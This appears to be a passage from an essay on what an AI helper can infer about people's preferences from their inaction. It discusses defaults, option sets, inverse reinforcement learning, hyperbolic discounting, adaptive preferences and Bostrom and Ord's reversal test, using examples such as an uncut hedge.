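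They also cite evidence that employees did not take the default as advice. If employees had thought the company was recommending the new default rate, those it had not enrolled automatically might have moved their contributions to that rate, but they did not.

### Asking, simplifying and watching newcomers

An observer who can intervene can learn more from inaction. The table starts from the first example and shows what each intervention would do if it worked perfectly.

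| Intervention | Notice | Able | Worth the cost | Discontented people who act | Ratio in favour of contentment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12% | 1.14 |
| Remove the obstacle | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 15% | 1.18 |
| Make the change free of effort | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 24% | 1.32 |
| Send a reminder | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% | 1.67 |
| Require a choice | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 80% | 5 |

Requiring a choice works best because everyone has to consider the question, and keeping the old arrangement takes as much effort as changing it. But someone with no opinion or no time may tick the first box. Goldin and Reck list the order of options among the arbitrary influences on choice, so removing the default doesn't remove all of them. It doesn't remove obstacles either.

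Making it easier to switch from a default can show what some of the undecided want, while still letting people ignore the question. In an invented example from Goldin and Reck, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. So 75% are consistent, meaning they make the same choice under either default, and 53% of those prefer to share. Suppose a simpler form changes the two figures to 45% and 50%. Now 95% are consistent. Of the 20% who became consistent, only a quarter (5% of all customers) want to share. An observer who assumed that they were like the original consistent customers would have expected about half.

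The simpler form also narrows the possible range for all customers from 40–65% to 45–50%. This reasoning holds only if the form affects how easily people choose and not what they want.

Watching newcomers, as Handel did in his study of health plans, requires no intervention, but it shows only what a person without a history would want. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which some students received a mug and others a chocolate bar. When offered a swap, about 90% kept what they had, although one would expect half of them to have received the gift they liked less. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have become attached to their gifts, in which case keeping them was no mistake. Someone who has cooked in the same kitchen for twenty years may likewise prefer its odd layout, and a newcomer's choice would then be a poor guide to what she wants.

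### Options the person never had

The observer also has to judge which changes were possible. Suppose 95% of tenants who dislike their wall colour notice that they could repaint, and 90% of those would find it worthwhile. If the lease allows painting, an unpainted wall favours contentment by 6.9 to 1. If the lease forbids it, an unpainted wall is no evidence either way. An observer who thinks both leases equally likely should use a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. Averaging over the possible sets of options is safer than assuming one, which could be wrong.

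Freedman and colleagues tested learners that were wrong about which options a person had in a set of lava experiments. When the best route was available to the person and the learner knew of it, a learner that assumed too few options tended to become overconfident, and one that assumed too many tended to be underconfident. The researchers suggest erring towards too many. That is reasonable for learning from demonstrations but riskier for learning from inaction, because a tenant who doesn't repaint looks content if the learner wrongly assumes he could. The researchers also chose most of their option sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

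In one experiment, the simulated person had a more human limitation. She considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and never reached that square. The learner assumed that she had considered the best route and rejected it, so it ended up less certain of her preferences than it should have been and lost 0.67 units of reward.

If someone chooses an option missing from the learner's list of possible options, the learner can detect that the list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues say it should then fall back on a safe policy. Inaction never reveals such an error, because every list includes doing nothing.

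### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Even perfect knowledge of a person's options and behaviour would not reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function (what she wants) combined with a planner that turns it into behaviour, biases included. They show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

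For the neighbour who never cuts his hedge, at least three combinations fit:

- He likes tall hedges and does what he likes.
- He hates tall hedges and always does what he likes least.
- He wants nothing at all and follows a fixed routine that doesn't include cutting hedges.

If their details are filled in suitably, all three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, including what the neighbour would do if someone offered to cut the hedge for free. Watching a person perform more varied tasks removes some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. It may not remove this ambiguity, because an observer could predict everything the neighbour would do and still not know which description is true.

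Choosing the simplest explanation probably won't pick out the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite adds very little length, because the program only has to reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner seek the lowest score. The fixed routine is probably simpler than the truth, because it describes only what the man does, while a realistic explanation must also specify which of his actions are mistakes. This last argument is informal, and the results depend on using a reasonable programming language.

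An observer therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake and which preferences are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation can't supply them. One example is the third assumption in Goldin and Reck's method, that people who choose consistently get what they prefer. Asking the neighbour requires another, that he usually means what he says, because his answer is also behaviour.

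People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. For example, hardly anyone would take seriously the idea that a man always does what he likes least. But shared assumptions are less help in choosing between inertia and a mild liking for tall hedges, because both are ordinary explanations.

### Models that include mistakes

Researchers can specify which mistakes people might be making and infer these together with their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate outcomes extra weight. In one version, the value of something d days away is divided by 1 + d. A person who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

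Discounting of this kind can keep a hedge uncut indefinitely. Suppose cutting it takes the owner 1 unit of effort on the day and brings him 1.8 units of pleasure the day after. Cutting it today is worth 1.8/2 − 1 = −0.1, so he doesn't. Cutting it tomorrow looks worth 1.8/3 − 1/2 = 0.1, so he plans to. The next day he makes the same calculation and postpones it again. A model that doesn't account for this bias would infer that he prefers the hedge as it is.

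Evans and colleagues illustrate their method with people walking to lunch. Alice heads for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in to temptation. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who saw only that Beth never walks down that street might infer a rule against it or a dislike of doughnuts, when in fact she avoids it because she likes doughnuts and expects she would give in.

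Beth's route also passes a noodle shop that is closed. If she doesn't know it is closed, she may have been on her way there and settled for the café. In the model, this remains a possible explanation alongside temptation. Similarly, a man who wrongly believes that the law protects his hedge would leave it alone whatever he thought of its height.

In one test, a person went to the doughnut shop on two trips and took the long route to the café on a third. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues, which allows for time inconsistency, gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges also chose the café. The most frequent choice therefore need not be the preferred one, but 59% is a weak conclusion. Because the person was fictional, the test compares the model with human opinion, not with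 anyone's real preferences. A model like this can find only the kinds of mistakes its designers included.

### When people stop wanting what they cannot have

The discontented people described so far still want something different, but people who can't get what they want sometimes stop wanting it. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Jon Elster named his book on the subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguishes this unintended change from a deliberate effort to want what one can have.

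The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with more serious cases, such as "the hopeless beggar" and "the dominated housewife", whose preferences may change to help them cope (cited in Nebel, 2015, *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*).

Suppose an obstacle prevents 100 people from changing something in their lives. Thirty would change it if they could, 40 once wanted to but no longer do, and 30 never minded. If someone removes the obstacle, the first 30 make the change. The 40 behave just like those who never minded, so an observer counts 70 people as content. That count correctly describes what they want now, but observing more of their current choices won't show whether a helper should be guided by it.

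Some adapted preferences are not suspect. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks it is often right to discourage hopes like those of a short child who wants to be the world's best basketball player. Nebel adds that even if giving up a wish is good for someone, this doesn't show that the life she settles for is better than the one she wanted.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey proposes, as a general test, that whether one life is better for a person than another should not depend on which one she is more likely to get. In his example, Erin fails as a dancer, becomes a painter, and trains herself to prefer painting. Dorsey concludes that her new preference doesn't make painting better for her.

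Nebel considers this test too strict because it also excludes good reasons for keeping things as they are, such as the effort or expense of switching. He would instead ask whether the thing preferred is bad in itself. A woman has reasons not to want to be dominated, whatever she has come to prefer. His test works well for Sen's cases, but somebody has to judge what is good or bad for her, and that judgement is one of the normative assumptions we can't infer from behaviour.

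Discounting a person's preference in this way can be criticised as paternalistic. A helper who overrides a woman's wishes because her circumstances shaped them is replacing her judgement with its own, and circumstances shape everyone's wishes. The helper may also be wrong to dismiss her view of her life as mere adaptation. Nebel points out that a disability may lead someone to projects and relationships that she values, so that she reasonably thinks better of her life than she would have from the outside.

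Yet if a helper accepts every adapted preference, the obstacle determines what people get. The helper can often avoid both errors by restoring the option and letting the person choose. For example, an assistant could tell the housewife how to open a bank account in her own name, without opening one for her. This helps less when places or money are scarce, because people who have given up hope are unlikely to apply.

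### Asking about the opposite change

People can also misjudge an arrangement because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others, that offered everyone the same six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep their service and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with the less reliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that any single study like this could have other explanations, but they think the evidence as a whole suggests a widespread bias.

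Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, should explain why the present level is better than those on either side. Most levels of most quantities are not the best among nearby levels, so without an explanation we have reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to people who oppose both raising and lowering human intelligence.

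There can be good reasons to keep things as they are. Changing may take more money and effort than it is worth, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system. The possible losses from a change may be larger than the possible gains. Evolution may have already found a good level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body.

Often the simpler explanation for a kept state is that somebody set it. If a man trims his hedge to two metres every month, it is unsurprising that he rejects both 1.8 and 2.2 metres. If the previous owner chose the height and he has only paid a gardener to maintain it, the same answers give more reason to suspect bias. The test is therefore most useful for arrangements that nobody now living with them chose, where inaction is least informative.

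A second version, the double reversal test, allows for the disruption and risk of changing. Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison in the water supply will slightly lower everyone's intelligence, and that a permanent treatment can offset the loss. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless someone intervenes. If nobody would want to prevent the rise, that is a reason to think the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

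In a household version, a draught might cool the living room by one degree, so the owner turns up the heating to compensate. If she later seals the draught and is glad of the extra warmth, she was probably wrong to think the old temperature was best. But a robot would have to ask her whether she is glad of it, because she might leave the heating up out of inertia.

Nebel argues that it can be rational to prefer something partly because it already exists, since people can have good reason to preserve a valuable thing even when a replacement would be somewhat better. In 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done better in blind taste tests, and customers objected to losing the original. A robot that swapped a chipped family teapot for a better one would make the same mistake. Bostrom and Ord designed their test for ethical judgements about consequences and accept that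 personal attachments may be reasonable, so they disagree with Nebel less about household objects than about public policy.

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook another way to pass the test, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they think. Bostrom and Ord themselves say that it applies to quantities that can vary continuously. It could help a robot ask about the height of a hedge or the temperature of a room, but not about a widow who keeps her husband's coat in the hall, because there is no opposite change to ask her about.
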